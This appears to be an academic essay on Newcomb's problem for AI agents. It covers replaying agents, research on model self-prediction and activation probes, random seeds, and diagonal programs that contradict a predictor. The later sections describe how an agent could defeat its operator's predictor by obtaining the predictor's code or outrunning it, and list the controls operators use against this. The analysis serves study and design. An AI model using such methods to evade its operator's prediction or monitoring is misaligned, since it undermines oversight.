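*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) identifies two difficulties with saved responses. First, if an agent asks a question that did not come up in the earlier run, there is no saved answer, and the operator needs a rule for handling it. Second, tools can change the world they report on. If the copy sells some shares, the operator has to restore the account before the original starts, or the two will face different situations. A practice account avoids this, as long as both runs use it.

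Newcomb's problem involves few of these demands. Once the agent has read the rules and the predictor's record, it can choose without consulting a website or a clock. If the operator restores the agent's memory and gives it no live tools, the predictor only has to replay one or a few model calls, and the replay can be exact. An agent that has to negotiate with people before it chooses would be much harder to replay, because nobody can record replies that people have not yet given.

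### Asking a model what it would do

A predictor who cannot rerun an agent may still be able to ask a model for a forecast. In 2024, Binder and colleagues further trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it predicted this behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model could draw on information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

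Later evidence is mixed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the advantage often appears only in simple settings and does not reliably carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation: models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model most resembles itself. It also mentions a test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

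*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a more successful experiment. Researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes, so the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. In a separate conversation, they then asked the models how much each attribute mattered to them. The models' answers correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 in one case and 0.50 in the other. For models without this training, the correlations were close to zero.

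A correlation can be roughly converted into an accuracy. Suppose a predictor uses a model's reported weights to calculate how much the model will prefer one option to another. If the calculated preference correlated at 0.5 with the model's actual preference, and both followed a bell curve centred on zero, they would favour the same option two times in three. That is well above the 0.5005 threshold but far below what a replay can achieve.

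Much of this research is about whether models have special access to their own workings. Newcomb's problem does not require such access, because an equally accurate forecast by a different model would serve just as well.

### Reading a decision before the model writes it

Someone who has a model's weights can also look for its decision in its internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple statistical formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a model to predict something about its output. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer. The models had to decide whether to call a tool in response to a user's request, such as a request to hear a song when the only available tool sets the volume. The researchers applied the probe before the model had written any reasoning.

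Esakkiraja and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case that ended in a tool call than to a random case that did not. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

AUROC is not an accuracy either, but it implies a minimum accuracy. If R is the probe's accuracy at the cutoff score where it is equally accurate on cases with and without a tool call, then a case of either kind falls on the wrong side of the cutoff with probability 1 − R. In a random pair with one case of each kind, both fall on the wrong side with probability (1 − R)², and the probe then ranks the pair in the wrong order. The AUROC can therefore be no higher than 1 − (1 − R)². An AUROC of 0.90 requires an R of at least 0.68, and this accuracy holds for both choices, as Neal's condition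 of equal accuracy requires.

The actual figure was probably higher, because a reading at the end of the reasoning matched the model's decision almost perfectly, and the early reading agreed with the final one more than 80 percent of the time.

The early signal also seems to influence the decision. When Esakkiraja and colleagues artificially strengthened or weakened it, they reversed up to 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests. Altering an unrelated signal reversed none. Slezak worried that a chooser might change her mind after the forecast. These models sometimes decided against the early reading, but usually they did not. The early state was therefore an imperfect common cause of the forecast and the choice. It also came before all of the written reasoning, unlike the signal in Slezak's electrode experiment.

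Early readings do not work for every decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required following a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. The main model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote out its reasoning and was right 98.7 percent of the time, but a probe could not identify its answer early. The probe's accuracy was 17.8 percent before the reasoning began and 18.1 percent halfway through, about the same as guessing. It was still no better 16 tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but reached 85.7 percent one token before.

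Han and colleagues also found that a probe can detect a word the model is about to write rather than a decision it has made. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time, while a similar probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time. This matters less for the tool-call experiment, where the early reading came long before the model stated its decision.

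Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested another model on general-knowledge questions: the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so they could not say which change caused the reversal. A plausible explanation is that a model can recall a fact at once but has to work out the answer to a puzzle. This fits the performance of a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) also reports late-forming decisions in models that could either act or abstain.

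If this explanation is right, an early reading should work for an agent that already has a settled view of Newcomb's problem but may fail for one that has to think it through. A replay works in both cases because it includes the agent's thinking.

Another reason to be careful about applying the tool-call results to Newcomb's problem is that the decisions in that experiment differed largely because the requests did. A probe could detect the difference before the model began to reason. A probe could likewise distinguish an agent whose instructions favour one-boxing from one whose instructions favour two-boxing. But if an agent's choice varies only because of random sampling, its internal state before the first token is the same every time, apart from rounding, so the probe will always make the same forecast, like the predictor in the last section who had read the code but lacked the seed.

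## Does random sampling defeat the predictor?

If an agent's choice varies only because of random sampling, nobody can tell which option it will choose by reading its internal state before it starts to reason. This seems to support the objection that Newcomb's problem is impossible. A chooser can decide by tossing a coin, which makes the choice as unpredictable as the toss. Language models do something similar by default, since they draw each token at random at any temperature above zero.

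Let p be the probability that an agent takes one box. Whether randomness removes the conflict between EDT and CDT depends on whether the predictor has the agent's random numbers and whether the agent knows p.

### Sharing the seed

Suppose an agent has a p of 0.9 and gets its random numbers from a seed. A predictor with the same seed can replay the run, so R is close to 1 for either choice. Knowing p doesn't help the agent, because its choice is still evidence of what it chose in the replay. If it takes both boxes, it also took both in the replay, so the opaque box is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,000, the same as for an agent that never randomised.

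*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, using an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. An opponent who can predict the generator's output wins every game, while an opponent who knows only the three probabilities gains no advantage.

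An agent could also improvise a rule, as in Neal's example of someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. If the agent is a program, replaying it automatically repeats the sum.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, because a predictor would need the machine's exact state and every random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. This is good reason to doubt that an outsider could replay an agent's choice, but a developer who runs the agent has the machine's state.

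Two parties who don't trust each other can also share random numbers. In a method from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each party puts a randomly chosen seed in its own program, and the programs combine the seeds to generate a single sequence. If one party chooses its seed at random, the other cannot bias the result. An agent's owner and a predictor could use this method to give the agent and its copy the same numbers.

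Hardware randomness is harder for the predictor to handle. A hardware generator turns physical noise into numbers, and if the agent draws one after the predictor has filled the boxes, the predictor can't have included it in a replay. But the agent can do this only if its operator lets it. The operator could instead draw the numbers in advance, give them to the copy and later feed them to the original, which could not tell them from fresh ones. If the agent does get fresh numbers, the predictor's accuracy is at most p, no better than if it had run the agent with a different seed.

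### Running the agent with a different seed

Suppose that the predictor runs the agent once with a seed of its own and fills the box if that run takes one box. With a p of 0.9, the box is full 90 percent of the time. The random numbers in the two runs are independent, so an agent that knows its p learns nothing about the box from its own act. The EDT sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
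- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

EDT now agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. The forecast is right 90 percent of the time if the agent takes one box but only 10 percent of the time if it takes both. EDT favours one-boxing only if the average of these two accuracies is above 0.5005. Here, if the first accuracy is p, the second is 1 − p, so the average is always 0.5.

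In an example of Neal's, the predictor looks much better, but the same problem arises. Half of the choosers take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart and always forecasts each group's usual choice, so it is right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But a chooser who has decided on a probability of 0.8 can deduce that the box is full. From her point of view, the forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

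A genuine case excludes this kind of inside knowledge. Neal considers a weaker condition, which requires only that, before she randomises, she thinks the forecast is 80 percent likely to be right. The example meets that condition, but there is still no conflict between the two theories over what she should do. She knows that the box is full, so under both theories she should take the extra $1,000.

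The objector is therefore right about what such an agent should do once it knows its p. The two theories still disagree about which p to choose. Against one independent run, an agent with probability p can expect:

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, by one percentage point adds $10,000 to the expected payoff and costs $10, so the best p is 1. Suppose the agent settles on p after the predictor has filled the box. EDT recommends a p of 1, because the predictor's run will probably have settled on the same value. CDT recommends a p of 0, because that run is already over. This is Newcomb's problem again, with a choice of probability instead of act. Choosing p at random doesn't avoid the problem either. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.5, its overall probability of one-boxing is 0.7, and the predictor's run also tosses a coin for p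 and then samples an act.

The predictor's run includes any last-minute reconsidering, so p already reflects it. At a p of 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, and one might object that this gives an EDT agent a reason to reconsider and take both boxes. But an agent that takes both boxes whenever it compares these values never had a p of 0.99. Its p is close to 0, and it will usually leave with $1,000.

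Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable here, which matters for agents that learn by trial and error. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, when rewards depend on the policy itself, learners that estimate the value of each act cannot settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable and may miss the best one.

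This could happen in Newcomb's problem to a learner that starts with a p of 0.9 and plays thousands of rounds, each against an independent run of its current policy. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average, so the learner does it more often. The box is then full less often, but two-boxing still earns $1,000 more on average. The learner keeps shifting until it takes both boxes every time and earns $1,000 a round.

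*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* contains a similar warning about regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single act would have earned. Designers of learning algorithms often try to keep regret low. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, expected reward rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1, but regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimised regret would therefore choose the policy with the lowest expected reward.

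### Does the agent know its own p?

An agent that doesn't know its p can learn something about it from its own act, and therefore something about the predictor's run. Suppose that half of all agents have a p of 0.95 and half have a p of 0.05, and that an agent has no way of telling which kind it is. If it takes one box, it probably has the higher p. The probability that the predictor's run also took one box is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. The same sum applies to two-boxing, so the accuracy is 0.905 for both choices. The EDT sums become:

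- One-boxing: 0.905 × $1,000,000 = $905,000
- Two-boxing: 0.095 × $1,001,000 + 0.905 × $1,000 = $96,000

CDT still recommends two-boxing, so the theories disagree about the act again, even though every agent randomises and the predictor has nobody's seed.

EDT can favour one-boxing even when the agent is only slightly uncertain about p, its probability of one-boxing. Let m and V be the mean and variance of the agent's beliefs about p. The probability that the predictor's run one-boxed is higher by V / (m × (1 − m)) if the agent one-boxes than if it two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing whenever this difference is greater than 0.001. A standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points is enough if m is 0.5, and one percentage point is enough if m is 0.9.

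Neal reaches an equivalent result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same prizes. If a player already knows exactly how often people like her and the other player cooperate, her own choice is no evidence about the other player's. But if she knows only as much as she would from seeing fewer than about 1,000 such choices, split evenly, her own choice is still enough evidence for EDT to recommend cooperating. Similarly, an agent that had split its earlier choices evenly would need a record of about 1,000 of them before its next choice became too little evidence to affect EDT's recommendation.

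A language model seems unlikely to know its p this well. If it answers with a single token, the computer calculates p only at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities, and only the chosen token goes back into the model's input. If the model reasons in writing first, nothing in the calculation corresponds to p, which is then an average over all the reasoning it might have written, weighted by likelihood. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations, so nobody can compute the average exactly.

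By the end of its reasoning, the model may be almost certain to take one box, but only given the reasoning it happened to write. The predictor's run started from the same prompt and may have produced different reasoning that led to taking both boxes. The model has seen only one sample of its own reasoning, which is some evidence about p, the probability of one-boxing given the prompt alone, but far from enough to estimate it precisely.

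An objector could reply that the written reasoning already contains all the evidence. Once the model has written that it will take one box, the final token provides almost no further evidence about p, so under EDT the model should take both boxes. This is right if the model weighs up its options only after reaching a conclusion. But that weighing is also part of its reasoning, and the predictor's run may include it. Arif Ahmed answers a similar objection about the Prisoner's Dilemma in a passage that Neal quotes. He argues that a player who knows her beliefs, desires and inclinations partway through deliberating still doesn't know which option they will lead to. She can find that out only by deciding, so until then she has to treat her decision as evidence about the other player's.

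The self-prediction experiments described earlier also suggest that models know their own tendencies only roughly. The experiments didn't measure p in Newcomb's problem, but the models' reports were far too rough to suggest that a model could estimate p to within one or two percentage points.

An operator could try to tell the model its p by running it 1,000 times and adding the result to the prompt. If p is near 0.5, the estimate would still have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, about the level at which EDT and CDT start to disagree. Adding the result might also change the model's p, so the operator would have to find a figure that stayed true after the model read it.

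### How the predictor fills the box

When the predictor doesn't have the seed, the best p depends on the rule for filling the box. Nozick's rule leaves the box empty for anyone the predictor expects to randomise, so an agent with a p of 0.99 would average $10. Neal compares this to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

The rule is also hard to apply to language models. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model running above temperature zero has a small chance of making the other choice unless its software discards unlikely tokens. If that counted as randomising, the predictor would leave the box empty for nearly every such model. Nozick seems to have had deliberate randomising in mind, such as tossing a coin, but it isn't obvious what would count as deliberate for a model whose operator sets the temperature.

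In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asked why a coin toss wouldn't get round the paradox, and Aaronson proposed a different rule in which the predictor works out p and fills the box with probability p. The expected payoff is the same as with one sampled run, and the best p is again 1, so he concluded that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox. He had already said something similar about quantum randomness in the brain, commenting on his 2005 blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* that the predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities. Neal observes that Aaronson's rule preserves the disagreement between EDT and CDT, but that the forecast may be right only half the time, which happens when p is 0.5.

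Aaronson's rule and a single sampled run differ mainly in how much the predictor has to compute. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) remarks that a predictor with an agent's source code might naturally calculate the agent's probabilities directly instead of sampling. This takes a single calculation for a model that answers with one token. For a model that reasons at length, the predictor has to rely on sampling, but one sample is enough to fill the box with probability p.

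A predictor might also run the agent several times and go with the majority. Neal considers this for a predictor who cannot measure or simulate a person perfectly and adds randomness to the simulations to represent what it doesn't know. With three runs, the predictor fills the box if at least two of them take one box, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³. The expected payoff is:

$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p)

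The payoff is highest where its slope is zero, at p × (1 − p) = 1/6,000, so the best p is about 0.99983. The agent then has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking the extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents on average. It loses the million only if at least two of the three runs take both boxes, which costs about 8 cents on average. That leaves a gain of about 8 cents over always taking one box. Neal admits that this is underwhelming, but it shows that randomising can increase the payoff. He also shows that EDT and CDT would both recommend this p to a chooser who knew how the predictor worked and thought she might be one of the simulations herself.

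More runs make it safer to lower p, because the majority becomes a more reliable guide to whether p is above one half:

| When the box is full | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never, if the agent randomises | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| With probability p | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If one sampled run takes one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If most of 3 runs do | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| If most of 101 runs do | 0.70 | about $1,000,290 |
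| If most of 10,001 runs do | 0.52 | about $1,000,475 |

With enough runs, an agent whose p is slightly above one half earns almost $1,000,500 on average, because it gets the million nearly every time and the other $1,000 almost half the time. The predictor is then little better than a coin toss at forecasting the act, although it has measured p very precisely.

Kovařík and colleagues found the same incentive in a game about trust. Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If it cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Alice loses the loan. For a fee, Alice can learn the robot's probability of cooperating, but not what it will do this time. She should lend if the probability is above about 83 percent, so Bob has no reason to set it higher. At that level, Alice cannot recover the fee because her expected profit from lending is zero, so in equilibrium she refuses to deal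 with him.

The game changes if Alice can also choose a safer arrangement with a smaller profit. Bob then has to keep the robot's probability of cooperating at about 88 percent, or Alice will switch to the safer arrangement. Both can profit if the fee is low enough. Aaronson's rule goes further, because any reduction in p makes the agent less likely to get the million.

In Newcomb's problem, randomising can gain at most $500 on top of the million, because the small prize is $1,000. It can matter more when the prizes are closer together. Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Dorothea decides once, while Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had sampled Dorothea's choice three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise done the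 opposite. Dorothea gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Her best policy is to cooperate 88 percent of the time, which earns an average of 2.19 points, compared with 2.08 for always cooperating.

### How much of the objection survives?

The objection succeeds if the predictor has to forecast the agent's act, the agent gets random numbers the predictor lacks, and the agent knows its own p to within about a percentage point. Under both EDT and CDT, the agent should then take both boxes. A simple program could meet the two conditions on the agent if it knew its own code and had access to a hardware random number generator, but a language model that reasons before it answers probably could not.

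Even for the simple program, the objection doesn't justify dismissing the problem. The theories still recommend different values of p, and there is little reason to randomise. Randomising loses money under Nozick's rule, under Aaronson's rule, and when the prediction is based on a single sampled run. When the prediction is based on the majority of runs, randomising gains less than $500. A developer who wants the theories to clearly recommend different acts, rather than different values of p, can give the copy the same random numbers as the original.

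## Can an agent defeat the predictor by predicting it first?

An agent that tosses a coin is only as unpredictable as the coin, but an agent that knew the forecast could make the predictor wrong every time by doing the opposite. Such an agent is the contrary chooser in Slezak's liar-paradox formula. A person has no obvious way to learn a forecast hidden in an opaque box, but a program might be able to learn it by running the predictor, if the predictor is also a program.

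### A program that contradicts its forecast

The contrary agent takes only a few lines of code:

```
def diagonal():
    forecast = predict(diagonal)
    if forecast == "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

Here `predict` is the predictor's code, which takes a program and returns a forecast of its choice. `diagonal` contains a complete copy of `predict` and runs it on `diagonal` itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The name comes from Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows how to build a sequence missing from any given list of infinite sequences by making it differ from the first sequence in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on.

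If `predict(diagonal)` returns "one box", `diagonal` takes both boxes, and if it returns "both boxes", `diagonal` takes one, so either forecast is wrong. The predictor can avoid a mistake only by never finishing or by declining to make a forecast. A predictor that works by running the program will never finish, because `diagonal` runs the predictor, which runs `diagonal` again, without end. A predictor that makes a forecast only when it has proved what the program will do will never find a proof, provided its logic proves only truths. Vladimir_Nesov (2012) writes in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that such forecasts become impossible rather than wrong.

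Nesov introduces the construction through the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. For any proposed checker, you can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "loops". The checker is wrong about that program, so no checker is right about every program.

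Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Taking one box is such a property. The proof generalizes `diagonal`. A program runs the supposed test on itself, then behaves like a program that lacks the property if the test returns yes, and like one that has it if the test returns no.

Programmers often work around Rice's theorem by checking an easier property. One of the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has to determine whether an opponent's output depends on the opponent's private random numbers. No program can determine this in every case, so this one checks whether the opponent ever reads those numbers, which is easy to observe.

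The proof shows only that each predictor fails on some program, which may be a different program for each predictor. `diagonal` contains the code of one particular predictor and contradicts only that one. Suppose this predictor takes an hour to return "one box". A second predictor can run `diagonal` for slightly more than an hour, see it take both boxes, and correctly leave the opaque box empty. You could then write a new agent that contradicts the second predictor, but a third predictor could run that agent too.

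The predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to reliably predict the agent it faces. It can fail on other programs it never meets, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without having solved chess.

### Which of them can finish first?

An objector could improve `diagonal` by making the predictor's code an input. A single program would then contradict any predictor whose code it received, if it had time to run that code. Two philosophical papers from the 1960s dealt with essentially this proposal before Nozick published anything on Newcomb's problem.

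Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a chooser who wants to falsify any forecast of his choice, whatever he loses by it. He has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out its implications before choosing. If that information implied a forecast, he could derive it too and would then do something else, making it false. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none.

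Scriven thought this went further than the familiar point that publishing a forecast can falsify it. A pollster can keep a forecast secret if publishing it would change the result, but Scriven's chooser can work out the forecast himself. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He also thought computers were an easy case, since one machine can be programmed to act contrary to the other's prediction and both can be given the same information.

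*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor must be able to do enough calculation to reach a forecast, or his failure shows only that he was a poor predictor. The chooser must be able to do enough to reproduce that forecast. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given chooser, some predictor can do enough, and for any given predictor, some chooser can. It doesn't follow that there could be a pair in which both finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe in such a pair, and took Scriven's conclusion as a reason to doubt that one could exist.

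When the agent and the predictor are both programs, whether the agent can defeat the predictor depends on how many steps each can run. Suppose the agent tries to run the predictor's code and do the opposite of what it predicts, but has a limit of 1,000,000 steps and takes both boxes if it runs out. The predictor runs the agent to the end, which takes more than 1,000,000 steps, so the agent can't finish running the predictor and takes both boxes. The predictor's run ends with this choice, so it correctly leaves the opaque box empty. If the predictor must instead answer within 1,000,000 steps and the agent has 3,000,000, the agent can finish running the predictor and contradict it. In both cases, the program with more computing time wins, and no contradiction arises.

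Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no time limit, who can put off choosing until he has worked out the prediction. They agreed that nobody could predict him. But the predictor could have no time limit either, and then neither would ever stop. Newcomb's problem gives the agent an advantage because the predictor has to finish before it fills the boxes. An agent with unlimited time to think afterwards would always have time to catch up. An operator who wants a reliable predictor should therefore set a deadline for the agent's choice.

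The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind has a formula it cannot prove, but does not give a single formula that none of them can prove. Lewis and Richardson accept the similar claim that every predictor has some chooser it cannot predict. But they thought Scriven clearly wanted the stronger claim that there is a single chooser whom no possible predictor could predict.

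Replaying the agent's program is the most accurate way to predict it, and also the predictor's best protection against being predicted first. The replay takes at least as many steps as the agent's whole computation, so no agent with a finite computation can run the replay to the end and then act on the result. Reasoning about the replay without running it doesn't help either, because the replay includes the same reasoning.

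For other kinds of predictor, an operator can withhold any of the things a contrary agent needs:

| What the agent needs | How the operator can withhold it |
|---|---|
| The forecast, or the predictor's code and data | Keep the box closed, and keep the code and data on a machine the agent cannot read |
| Enough computing time to finish running the predictor | Set a deadline, or use a predictor that does more computation than the agent can |
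| Any random numbers the predictor used | Draw them privately, for instance from a hardware generator |

Closing the box does not stop an agent from contradicting the forecast if the agent can work out the forecast for itself. Private random numbers are a weak defence if they rarely change the forecast. If a predictor reverses one forecast in ten at random, an agent that has the predictor's code but not its random numbers will still contradict nine forecasts out of ten.

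The agent also needs a reason to contradict the forecast, and money doesn't provide one. If the agent learns that the predictor forecast two-boxing, contradicting the forecast means leaving with nothing instead of $1,000. An agent that cares only about money takes both boxes whatever it learns. Even a contrary agent can't always defy every predictor. Scriven notes that a chooser with n options can defy at most n − 1 conflicting predictions, so if two predictors disagree about an agent with two options, one of them will be right.

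An agent that can work out the forecast has the kind of inside knowledge that Neal excludes from a genuine case, so it doesn't face Newcomb's problem. To dismiss the problem altogether, the objector would have to show that agents in general can get the predictor's code and run longer than it does, but ordinary access controls are enough to keep most agents from getting the code.

### Deducing the forecast from the choice

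A recent version of the objection doesn't require the agent to run anything. thiagovscoelho (2026), in *Newcomb’s problem is incoherent*, lists four assumptions:

1. You know that the predictor is accurate.
2. You know that you will do whatever you think best.
3. You know which choice you think best.
4. You don't know the forecast.

If you conclude that one-boxing is best, then by the second assumption you know that you will take one box, and by the first you know that the predictor forecast this. So the million is in the box, and taking both now looks better. If you conclude that two-boxing is best, you can deduce the forecast in the same way. The four assumptions therefore can't all be true. In thiagovscoelho's view, a situation that lacks any of them isn't really Newcomb's problem.

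The four assumptions conflict, at least if the predictor is certain to be right. (At an accuracy of 0.9, you could be confident of the forecast but wouldn't know it.) But the puzzle doesn't require all four to hold at once. While you are deliberating, you don't yet know which choice you think best, so the third assumption is false. Once you have decided, you can infer the forecast, so the fourth is false. Inferring the forecast is harmless for a two-boxer, who expects an empty box anyway.

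The one-boxer infers from her decision that the box is full, and is tempted to take the other one too. But if she takes both, she was wrong to think that she would take only one. That was her only reason for thinking the box was full, so she can no longer infer that it is.

Nesov describes how to build an agent for which the third assumption stays false until the agent acts. His agents reason by formal proof, and they can go wrong if they prove in advance what they will do, because anything then follows logically from supposing that they do something else. To prevent this, he applies the diagonal trick to the agent's own proofs. If the agent proves within its first N steps of reasoning that it will take a certain action, it takes a different one. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so an agent whose logic proves only truths will never find one within N steps. N must be large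 enough for the agent to finish comparing its options. The agent then decides without knowing its decision beforehand, and a predictor with more computing time can still predict it correctly every time.

### When the agent can see inside the box

Diagonalisation causes real trouble when the predictor has to reveal its forecast. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. If it takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't, it falsifies the forecast without needing the predictor's code or the computing time to simulate it.

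Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, conclude that nobody can set up the scenario for an agent that always does the opposite of the forecast it is given. The predictor must either be inaccurate or withhold its forecast from the agent. They compare this to mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the construction crew will read the map and build the road somewhere else.

Running a copy of the agent doesn't let the operator match the box's contents to the agent's choice. The copy takes both boxes if it sees that the box is full and one box if it sees that the box is empty, and the real agent will do the same.

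*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids the contradiction by changing what the predictor forecasts. The predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Every deterministic agent, including a contrary one, either would or would not do this, and an operator can find out which by running a copy of the agent with an input that shows a full box.

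A deterministic agent has four possible policies. Under the original rule, the predictor fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing, whatever the agent sees. The last column shows what each policy earns under the revised rule if the predictor makes no mistakes:

| On seeing a full box, takes | On seeing an empty box, takes | Forecasts that would come true under the original rule | Payoff under the revised rule |
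|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One box | Both | Either | $1,000,000 |
| Both | One box | Neither | $0 |

The contrary agent in the last row defeats the original rule but does worst under the revised one. The predictor finds that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it puts nothing in the glass box that replaces the opaque one. The agent then takes only that box and gets nothing.

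The third policy causes a milder problem under the original rule, because either forecast would come true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the predictor can then control the agent by choosing which forecast to reveal. Under the revised rule, the third policy is the best of the four if the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that an agent that sees an empty box because of a wrong forecast can still take the $1,000.

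The revised problem is coherent, but it differs from the standard one because an agent that has seen the million knows it is there whatever it does next. Both EDT and CDT then recommend taking both boxes, and only a theory such as FDT, which evaluates the whole policy, recommends leaving the $1,000. The contrary agent therefore shows that one way of stating the transparent version is faulty, but it doesn't affect the standard version, in which the agent chooses without seeing whether the million is there.

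### When the agent is the stronger party

Gary Drescher described a case in which an agent does badly because it can predict its predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons and how much computing power it has, without running the agent. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and runs it in full before choosing. The agent therefore learns the forecast, and since nothing it does now will change that forecast, it takes both boxes. But the predictor had foreseen that the agent would do this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

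This case, known as "agent simulates predictor", involves no contradiction, because the forecast is right. Oddly, though, extra computing power costs the agent almost a million dollars. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have taken one box, and the predictor could have foreseen that too.

The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions, which show that the outcome depends on more than computing power. Both use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the much stronger axioms on which most of mathematics rests. ZFC can prove that PA's theorems are true, but PA can't do the same for ZFC.

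In one version, the predictor looks for a proof in PA of what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves one-boxing. The agent looks through proofs in ZFC, up to a certain length, for the action that guarantees the highest payoff. Because ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true, the agent can prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box, without first finding out whether the box is full. It therefore takes one box and gets the million.

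The other version swaps the two systems. The agent now searches for proofs in PA without a length limit, so it can trace every step of the predictor's bounded search and prove what is in the box. But it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both pays $1,001,000, and it would take both. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty. A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be reasonable here, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's logic is consistent.

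Drescher's agent would have done better not to try to predict the predictor. A program that consists only of `return "one box"` gets the million even from a very weak predictor, because its choice is obvious from its code. Giving a general reasoner the same advantage is harder. Nesov suggests a rule under which the agent takes both boxes if it deduces, early in its reasoning, that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. Since the early deduction would make the agent take both, it could never be correct, and a sound reasoner won't make it. The agent may still find a short proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if the agent takes one box, and act on that proof.

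Wei Dai objected in the comments that an agent searching through all proofs up to some length would eventually reproduce the predictor's run and learn the forecast anyway. Nesov answered that the agent should decide long before then. He said that formally proving this works was an open problem.

An agent in Drescher's position knows the forecast before it acts, so EDT and CDT agree about the act. They disagree instead about which policy to adopt, as they do for an agent that knows its own probability of one-boxing. An agent that could choose beforehand whether to run the predictor would stand to gain a million dollars by not running it.

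### Forecasts that are partly random

The contrary agent and the predictor are in effect playing Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, neither heads nor tails would be a consistent choice for either of them. The standard solution in game theory is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to prediction.

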